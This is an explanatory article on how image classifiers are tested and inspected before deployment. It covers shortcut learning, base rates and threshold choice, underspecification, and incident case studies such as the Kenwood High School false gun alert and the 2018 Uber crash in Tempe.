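# Interpretability methods for verifying image classifiers before deployment

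## What an image classifier computes and what it means to inspect one

An image classifier is a trained program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Some classifiers are used in medical diagnosis or driverless cars, where a wrong label can injure somebody. Before release, developers normally run a classifier on images whose correct labels they already know and report its accuracy, the share of those images it labels correctly. Inspecting a classifier means examining what it bases its outputs on. The tools for this come from the field of interpretability, which many papers call explainable AI, and the practical question is whether they find faults that accuracy testing misses.

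### From pixels to an action

Suppose a sheep farmer mounts a camera beside the pasture and wants a siren to go off when a wolf walks past, but not when the neighbour's husky does. Software shrinks each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the classifier's entire input is 49,152 numbers.

Those numbers go into a layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, often through dozens of layers. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and patches of colour. Deeper units often respond to things people have names for, such as fur or an eye, and much of the work on inspection depends on how far this is true.

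Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds to one small patch, and only deeper layers combine distant parts of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and can mix information between any two tiles at every layer.

The last layer produces one raw score per label. Most classifiers convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With raw scores of 2.0 for "wolf" and 0.5 for "husky", the wolf's share is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for the husky. People call these numbers probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 82 of every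 100 photographs given 0.82 for "wolf" show wolves. A classifier with only these two labels also can't output "neither", so for a photograph of a sheep, softmax still divides the full 1.00 between wolf and husky.

If an image classifier's score controls a siren, someone has to choose the threshold at which the siren sounds. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from its machine learning course, explains this with a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. Changing the threshold changes where the second email goes without changing the network's output.

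### Counting right and wrong answers

The network learns its weights from labelled images, without a written definition of a wolf or any other class. The weights usually start out random. A training algorithm then repeatedly runs the images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

A large network can memorise its training images, so developers test it on different ones. They usually split their images at random into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions (for example, to decide when to stop training), and leave the test set untouched until the end. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained nine classifiers by the ordinary method. Seven of them labelled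 every training image correctly, but none did so on the validation images.

Now give the farmer a test set of 1,000 photographs, 100 of wolves and 900 of huskies, and set the threshold at 0.5. The numbers here are invented:

| | Siren | No siren |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf (100 photographs) | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| Husky (900 photographs) | 45 false alarms | 855 correct silences |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. The accuracy is (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5 percent, but a siren that never went off would score 90 percent on the same photographs. The four cells are more informative because they show that the siren misses one wolf in ten and that 45 of its 135 alarms are for dogs.

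Lowering the threshold generally means fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A farmer who would rather be woken by a false alarm than lose a sheep will lower it. Researchers often compare classifiers by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image (here, a wolf) above a random negative one (a husky). Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

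### Right answers for the wrong reason

The field's stock example of wolves and huskies comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing Google network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice, and eight of the ten predictions they showed participants were correct. The experiment shows that a snow detector can pass for a wolf detector, but not how often this happens by accident.

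Snow is a spurious feature in those photographs because it correlates with a label in the data but is not part of what the label means. A classifier's reliance on a spurious feature is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) more formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation holds in every image of the dataset.

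Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. In the running example, a classifier sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds, and the water in the background is spurious only because the classifier was meant to go by the bird. If the goal were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish spurious correlations by their source. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain that correlation. Other correlations come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others. More careful collection can remove the signature, but the correlation with water will remain unless someone deliberately looks for waterbirds away from water.

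A classifier can learn to rely on snow even when the wolf is clearly visible, mostly because training only minimizes error, and any rule that lowers error will do. Networks tend to learn simpler features first, and white ground is simpler than the build of an animal. If the relevant feature is also noisier than the spurious one, as with blurred animals on crisp snow, the spurious one may predict the label better in the available data.

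If 90 of the wolf photographs and 45 of the husky photographs have snow in them, a pure snow detector produces exactly the numbers in the farmer's table. So does a classifier that uses the animal's build and gets 10 blurred wolves and 45 blurred huskies wrong. Nobody can tell the two apart from the accuracy or from any of the four cells. The AUC doesn't help much either, because a program that gives every snowy photograph one high score and every other photograph one low score has an AUC of 0.925 here, with ties counting half. In July, when there is no snow, the snow detector misses every wolf, but its accuracy is 90 percent if nine in ten passing animals are still huskies.

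Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the same thing with an actual network. They trained it to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement. But at least three rules would classify those images correctly, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test images come from the same source as the training images, no test score can show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between location and label, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. This was a toy problem with a very simple type of network, and they note that a convolutional design would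 have ruled out this shortcut. But the test has the same limitation whatever the network, because shuffling a collection of images before dividing it puts the same coincidences into both the training and test sets.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from different sources. Defining a shortcut as reliance on a spurious feature is more useful for checking a classifier before release, because an examiner can then identify a shortcut before the classifier has failed.

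With real images the gap can be very large. Delzer and Bender used, among other datasets, microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in tint. They selected the images so that 98 percent of the healthy tissue had one tint and 98 percent of the cancerous tissue had the other. The resulting classifier scored 99.0 percent on its 200 validation images. The two it misclassified were the only images in one of the groups that went against this correlation. Its accuracy fell to 55.3 percent on a larger test set with equal numbers of every combination of tint and diagnosis. Because they strengthened the correlation deliberately, this result is weak evidence of how large the gap typically is.

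Their other medical dataset is closer to ordinary practice because they didn't alter it. It contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to determine whether a follicle has started to grow. The correct criterion is the arrangement of the cells around the follicle. Follicles that have started to grow are usually also bigger, but size is not a valid criterion. The classifier got 84.5 percent of the test images right overall and 48.1 percent in the worst of the four combinations of size and stage. The test set had only about 150 images, so the second number is rough.

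Delzer and Bender could break the scores down by tint and by size because they already knew to worry about both. A developer who has never thought about tint has no reason to sort the images by it, and would see only the overall score of 99 percent.

A classifier's answer is right if the label matches the image. Its reason is right if the output depends on features relevant to the task, so that swapping the wolf for a husky would change the output and removing the snow would not. We can check an answer against a list of correct labels, but to check a reason we have to find out what the output would have been for other images, or what happened inside the network. Deciding which reasons are wrong also takes some care. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim in medicine may be to improve on human judgement, in which case a feature that no doctor uses could as easily be a discovery as a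 shortcut.

### Three questions before release

Engineers usually call checking whether a classifier meets its specification "verification". A specification is a list of requirements written beforehand, such as an accuracy of at least 94 percent on a named test set and an answer within half a second. The snow detector meets this specification if it is fast enough.

*Does it suit the intended use?* Checking this is called validation. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes validation as confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The agency wants test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and measurements that show whether results carry over beyond the training conditions. For a farmer who keeps sheep outdoors all year, that means testing on summer photographs.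 It could also mean an external test, on images from a source that supplied none of the training data, such as a farm in another valley.

The word "validation" causes some confusion because machine-learning developers also use it for the stage at which they tune a model. A high score on a validation set is therefore not validation in the regulator's sense. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises medical device manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning when they apply to sell a device.

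Inspecting a classifier means finding out what it bases its answers on. NIST likewise distinguishes how and why a system reached a decision from what happened. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict in January that it will fail in July, without any summer photographs. But a classifier may rely only on the animal and still confuse wolves and huskies half the time, so finding that it uses the right features does not replace counting its errors.

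Researchers carry out an audit when they systematically investigate this question for one or more finished classifiers and report their method and findings. They can use three families of methods. An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributed to one output, so for the snow detector it should mark the ground. Methods that read learned features search inside the network for units, or combinations of units, that correspond to something people can name, such as snow or fur. A counterfactual image is a realistic altered copy of an image that makes the classifier change its answer. If only the snow is missing from the copy, the examiner has probably found the shortcut.

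## Incident investigations: how a harmless-looking misclassification becomes dangerous

Two classifiers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what their labels trigger. If a photo app labels a husky "wolf", it misfiles a picture. If the same label sets off a siren on a sheep farm, it keeps someone awake, and if it fires a gun, it kills a neighbour's dog.

Suppose that in the farmer's table of 1,000 photographs, each false alarm costs $1 in lost sleep and each missed wolf costs a $200 sheep. The 10 misses and 45 false alarms then cost $2,045. If the farmer lowers the threshold so that misses fall to two and false alarms rise to 150, accuracy drops from 94.5 to 84.8 percent, but the total cost drops to $550. If the scores were true probabilities, the cheapest rule would be to sound the siren whenever staying silent has the larger expected cost. If p is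 the probability of a wolf, that means 200p > 1 − p, so the siren should sound whenever p is above 1/201, or about half a percent.

Inspecting the classifier alone can't show how much harm an error will cause, because the harm depends on what people and machines do with the label. An error that looks harmless in testing can become dangerous in at least four ways. A person or a machine may respond to a false label with far more force than the evidence justifies. The target may be so rare that nearly every alarm is false. Another part of the system may use the label in a calculation that goes wrong when the label changes. And a shortcut the classifier has learned may cause minor errors in one setting but serious ones in another.

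### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, on their security cameras. The Baltimore Banner reports a three-year, $2.6 million contract and 9,500 cameras. Detecting objects in video is harder than labelling a whole image, because the software has to find the part of the frame that might show a gun as well as score it. The scoring is still a form of classification, and a detector can learn shortcuts just as an image classifier can.

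Several people review a detection before it can reach the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the first step, in which Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at any detection above a set threshold and forward some of them to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff should then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody does anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their awareness.

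On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. If everyone had followed the procedure, the error would have taken up about two minutes of three people's time.

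At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The software had produced an image for people to review, but the message that reached the patrol cars expressed no doubt.

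In their legal complaint, summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the students say that at least six police cars then pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They say the officers made Allen and three friends kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

In November 2025, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal had opened a text message, followed its link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that they also warned that the district loses control of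 an alert once the police are involved. They recommended training staff and police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

So part of the failure was procedural. A cancellation that never reached the patrol cars would have been just as dangerous if the software had been right 999 times in 1,000. But more accurate software would have created fewer chances for this mistake, so what triggered the alert also matters.

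The inspector general and the company gave different accounts of what caused the alert. The investigators concluded that the software had not taken the blue chip bag for a threat. They attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers near the hip or pocket. Matthews reports that they also mentioned that the object was reflective. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. If the hand mattered most, the software may also react to phones and keys, whereas if the glare did, shiny packaging is the greater risk.

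The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias" because, The Baltimore Banner reports, the software doesn't consider race or gender and focuses only on a moving object. Allen's grandfather, who had asked whether the alert had to do with his grandson being Black, was not persuaded. The reason doesn't fully support the conclusion, because software with no input for race can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example if it has more trouble separating a dark hand from a dark object in poor light. Ruling that out would require comparing false-alert rates between groups of students.

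On 17 November 2026 Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, sets out their case in *Omnilert*. They allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully and that Omnilert was negligent. They also allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using this or any comparable system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

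Some of these allegations are better supported than others. The timing of the principal's report matches the district's own timeline. The claim that the software gave a 90 percent probability of a gun comes only from the plaintiffs (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes a charge that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Taken literally, that charge is hard to reconcile with the fact that two officials and a police representative cancelled the alert within two minutes. The narrower charge, that the protocols could not stop a cancelled alert from reaching armed officers, is consistent with the inspector general's findings.

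### Why most alarms for a rare target are false

Guns are very rare among the things that schoolchildren carry, and this alone makes most alarms false, even with excellent software. Suppose a system screens a million objects, ten of which are guns. It catches 99 percent of the guns and raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of everything else. On average it produces this table:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
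|---|---|---|
| Gun (10 objects) | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Something harmless (999,990 objects) | 1,000 | 998,990 |

The accuracy is 99.9 percent. But only 9.9 of the roughly 1,010 alarms are for guns, or about 1 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The probability of a gun given an alarm is the share of objects that are guns and set off an alarm, divided by the share of all objects that set one off:

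(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

A program that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.999 percent. The AUC would be about 0.99 here, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either. It would stay the same if guns were a thousand times more common, because it only compares the system's scores for guns with its scores for other things.

Catching every gun instead of 99 percent of them barely helps, since only 10 alarms in 1,010 would then be real. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, and they would need a very large test set to confirm that they had. The easier remedy is to have a person review each alarm. If reviewers removed 96 percent of the false alarms and kept every gun, 40 false alarms would remain, and about a fifth of the alarms they passed on would be real.

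According to Matthews, the inspector general in Baltimore County found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software had flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required anyone to notify the police. If both percentages cover the same period, then out of every 1,000 objects flagged, about 40 reached the district and fewer than one led to a police notification.

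The students' lawyers cite the investigation for their claim that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this misreads the figures, because an alert that didn't require the police was not necessarily a mistake. Some alerts were for replica weapons, which a gun detector arguably should flag, and others were for objects that deserved a closer look. The share of alerts that are false is also different from the software's error rate. In the example above, 99 percent of the alarms are false even though the system is right about 99.9 percent of the objects. The Baltimore figure also leaves out everything the monitoring staff had already discarded, and it doesn't cover missed guns.

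An alert by itself justifies little, since more than 99 in 100 of the alerts that had already passed one human check gave no cause to call the police. If the software did score Allen's hand at 90 percent, a principal might well have read this as a 90 percent chance of a gun. That reading would be badly wrong if most of the forwarded alerts carry similar scores. Staff who cancel harmless alerts week after week may also begin to do so by habit, and could then cancel an alert for a real gun.

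### A missed gun at Antioch High School

In January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed another student, wounded others and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but gave no alert before the gunfire began, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), which also notes that the marketing had promised detection "before a shot is fired". An injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. Matthews reports the student's claim that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit the system. No court has established any of this.

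The software may not have misclassified anything at Antioch. If the handgun stayed out of the cameras' view until the first shot, no classifier could have found it, and the fault would be in where the cameras were placed or what the sellers promised. If a camera did capture the gun, the software either failed to pick it out or scored it below the threshold. In the last case, a lower threshold would have helped, but it would also have produced more false alerts like the one at Kenwood. Choosing a threshold therefore means weighing the harm from missed guns against the harm from false alerts, which is much greater if police might respond to those alerts with guns drawn.

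A false alarm and a missed gun can also have the same cause. Suppose a detector relies on the way people hold guns, with the hand near the hip and something protruding at an angle. A student who holds a snack that way sets off an alert, which staff can usually cancel. The same shortcut might lower the score of a gun held in an unusual way. There is no evidence that this happened at Antioch, and even at Kenwood the role of posture is disputed. But the possibility is a reason to care about the cause of a false alarm even when it did no harm.

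The farmer's snow detector has the same problem. Its false alarms for huskies in winter only disturb the farmer's sleep, but in summer it misses wolves that kill sheep. A similar argument supports inspecting medical classifiers, since a shortcut that does no damage at one hospital may cause the classifier to miss a disease at another.

### A label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had computed second by second.

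The software sorted the objects around the car into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", then predicted where each would go. It gave each object a goal based on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. The prediction also used the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software stopped using this history whenever the label changed, and it treated an object just relabeled "other" as standing still.

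The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The complete sequence of labels is in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
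| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road the whole time. Two or three consecutive positions would have revealed her sideways movement, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and started again from one. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assigned her a goal along the road. A wrong label that stayed the same might have done less harm, since the software would have kept several seconds of her movement towards the car's lane.

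The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but a momentary correct label would probably not have saved her. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her crossing only from her observed speed and direction, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In an ordinary test of the classifier, labeling a person pushing a bicycle as "bicycle" would look like one of the less serious errors.

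The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent the crash within its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. A rough calculation puts the stopping distance under those limits at about 42 metres from 45 miles per hour, a distance the car covered in just over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would therefore have left barely enough time to stop.

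It then suppressed braking for a full second, which was most of the time left before the crash. Like the staff review of gun alerts, this delay was a response to false alarms, which Uber worried would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but she had been looking down towards her phone. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

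The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, without fully replacing them. The changing label was one failure among several. The labels in the record came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, although the car also had cameras. The crash is evidence that a wrong label can disrupt the calculations that follow it, but it provides little evidence about image classifiers in particular.

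After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, which used the sensor data recorded in the crash, a September 2018 version of the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

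### What investigators can recover

Incident investigators are good at establishing consequences, such as who received an alert, when someone cancelled it and why a car didn't brake. Their findings about procedure are often specific enough to act on, as in Baltimore County and Tempe. Neither a test set nor an attribution map would have revealed that a principal could miss a text message while zooming in on a photograph.

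Incident investigations can't show how often harmless-looking misclassifications become dangerous, because they start from cases in which something went wrong and somebody noticed. Earlier incidents may also not help predict the next one. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, but none suggested that the software might keep changing its label for a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two, the Uber car hit something, a parked car in one case and a bent post beside a bicycle lane in the other. In the remaining two, a passer-by damaged a stationary Uber car.

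Investigators rarely discover what in the input caused the wrong label. For many incidents, the public record consists of news reports. The Kenwood entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, covers the false alert, the handcuffing, the outcry and the official review, and mentions another reported false alert at nearby Parkville High. Even the NTSB, which had comprehensive data from Uber, did not establish which features of the laser readings led the software to label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, though it did establish which labels the software produced and what followed from them.

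An experiment could probably settle the dispute between the inspector general and Omnilert over Kenwood. An examiner would edit one detail at a time in the original frames and run them through the version of the software in use that evening. The inspector general is right if the score stays high when the examiner dulls the glare on the bag but drops sharply when the examiner makes the hand hang straight down, and Omnilert is right if the reverse happens. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor Matthews mentions anyone trying this.

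## What accuracy tests, wider tests and formal proofs can establish

The experiment on the Kenwood frames would explain an error that has already happened. Before release, a developer has only test results and must use them to predict how the classifier will perform on images that nobody has taken yet. An accuracy test supports that prediction if the test images and the new images are all independent random draws from the same population. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about average performance on future data from that population. Images from a different camera, clinic or season come from a different population, so the contract doesn't cover them.

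### How much a perfect score proves

Within those terms, the guarantee is strong enough to calculate. Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of the images from some source. It gets a random image right with probability 1 − p, and n images in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Now suppose it has just labelled n test images without a single failure. To find out how high p could still be, look for the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

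(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no failures on n test images, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of tests of that size.

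To show that a classifier fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images, a developer needs to test it on about 30,000 images without a failure, because the upper bound on the failure rate after n images with no failures is 3/n. If one image fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 47,000 images. The gun detector that needed a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would have to process 300,000 pictures of harmless objects without a false alarm.

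The rule applies separately to each kind of error. Only 100 of the farmer's 1,000 test photographs show wolves, so even if the classifier caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The images also have to be independent. Thirty thousand frames from one evening's video show the same few animals in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 30,000 independent images.

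### A ruler beside the mole

Doctors sometimes lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole before photographing it. Suppose that in one clinic's archive a ruler appears in 96 percent of the malignant photographs and 4 percent of the benign ones. A classifier that ignores the skin and answers "malignant" whenever it finds a ruler would produce this table on 1,000 photographs:

| | "Malignant" | "Benign" |
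|---|---|---|
| Malignant (500 photographs) | 480 | 20 |
| Benign (500 photographs) | 20 | 480 |

The classifier's accuracy is 96 percent and its AUC is 0.96. A second clinic, which doesn't use rulers, then buys it. There the classifier labels every photograph benign, so it misses every cancer. The AUC falls to 0.5, but if only 2 percent of the moles there are malignant, the accuracy rises to 98 percent.

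More testing on the archive wouldn't have revealed that the classifier relied on rulers. Increasing the test from 1,000 photographs to 100,000 would reduce the margin of error around 96 percent from about 1.2 percentage points to about 0.12, but the developer would only learn more precisely how well a ruler predicts cancer in that archive. The classifier will still get about 96 percent of the first clinic's new photographs right, as long as the staff there keep taking them the same way.

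### Equal scores, different classifiers

If the ruler predicts the label better than any feature of the skin, classifiers trained on this archive for accuracy alone will tend to use it. But if a classifier could also score 96 percent by using the skin, training can produce either classifier, and nothing in the procedure favours the one a doctor would want. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on images from the training source. Which one the developer gets may depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training.

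They tested this by training the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. For everyday photographs they used ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million other images. Then they ran all the copies on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary accuracy score does not determine. Some of these tests used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial corruption. Another used ObjectNet, photographs that volunteers took of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

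| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary images but differed much more on some of the others. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of how well it handled corrupted ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on about 25 percent of ImageNet pictures from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on about 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures.

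These differences are still small compared with the accuracy that every copy lost in the stress tests. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while changing the seed typically changed the result by two or three. A developer would learn most of this from stress-testing a single copy.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that had supplied none of the training images. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) could easily explain. Two of the copies produced similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A hospital with that camera could therefore get a better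 or worse product depending on the random seed used in training, which is chosen arbitrarily.

A similar experiment with ten skin classifiers provides weaker evidence. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies within some skin types than it did overall, but sampling noise could explain this in three of the four types tested. The fourth type had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak support when it is the lowest of four, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

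The image experiments measured scores, so they don't show which features each copy used. The most direct evidence that a seed can change a shortcut comes from the paper's language models. One hundred copies did about equally well at judging whether two sentences mean similar things. But they differed in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched real employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

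In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and the best runs passed 95. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 percentage points. Their higher scores were mostly luck with those particular test images, and all the networks were about equally accurate on the source as a whole. When the test images came from a different source, accuracy varied meaningfully with the random seed. These results suggest that test accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new images from the same source, but not necessarily on images from a different one.

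For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that if two copies of the same model can differ by chance, a developer needs stronger evidence than usual before claiming that one model beats another.

### Testing beyond the original source

Developers can look for these differences deliberately with wider tests. How well that works depends on the test, as the ruler example illustrates:

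| Test | What the tester does | Result for the ruler reader |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroups | Scores malignant photographs with and without a ruler separately | 100 percent right with a ruler, 0 percent without |
| External test | Uses photographs from another clinic | Fails if that clinic has no rulers, passes if it has the same habit |
| Altered images | Erases the ruler and leaves the skin alone | "Malignant" changes to "benign" every time |
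| Corruptions | Blurs, darkens or pixelates the photographs | Passes while the ruler stays visible |

Subgroup tests can use existing photographs, but a subgroup often contains too few for a precise estimate. Only 20 of the 500 malignant photographs in the example lack a ruler. If a better classifier got all 20 right, its miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 malignant photographs without a ruler. Because only 4 percent of the malignant photographs lack one, the clinic would need to collect about 7,500 to get that many. Delzer and Bender similarly could not reliably choose between versions of a classifier, because their validation sets contained too few images that went against the spurious correlation.

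An external test covers many differences at once, including some the tester hasn't thought of, but its result is usually an average, which can hide failures on particular groups of images. Earlier studies found that classifiers that score higher on data from their own source also tend to score higher on external data, and many researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups of images on which classifiers with higher scores on their own source tend to score lower on external data.

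In one case, they trained a large set of classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an X-ray shows anything abnormal, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. The correlation between the classifiers' scores on the original collections and on the fifth was 0.86, so improving the first score seemed to improve the second. They then used an optimisation procedure to select images from the fifth collection for which this correlation was as low as possible. On a selection of 55,000 X-rays, or 77 percent, it was −0.60. Classifiers that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged heart region.

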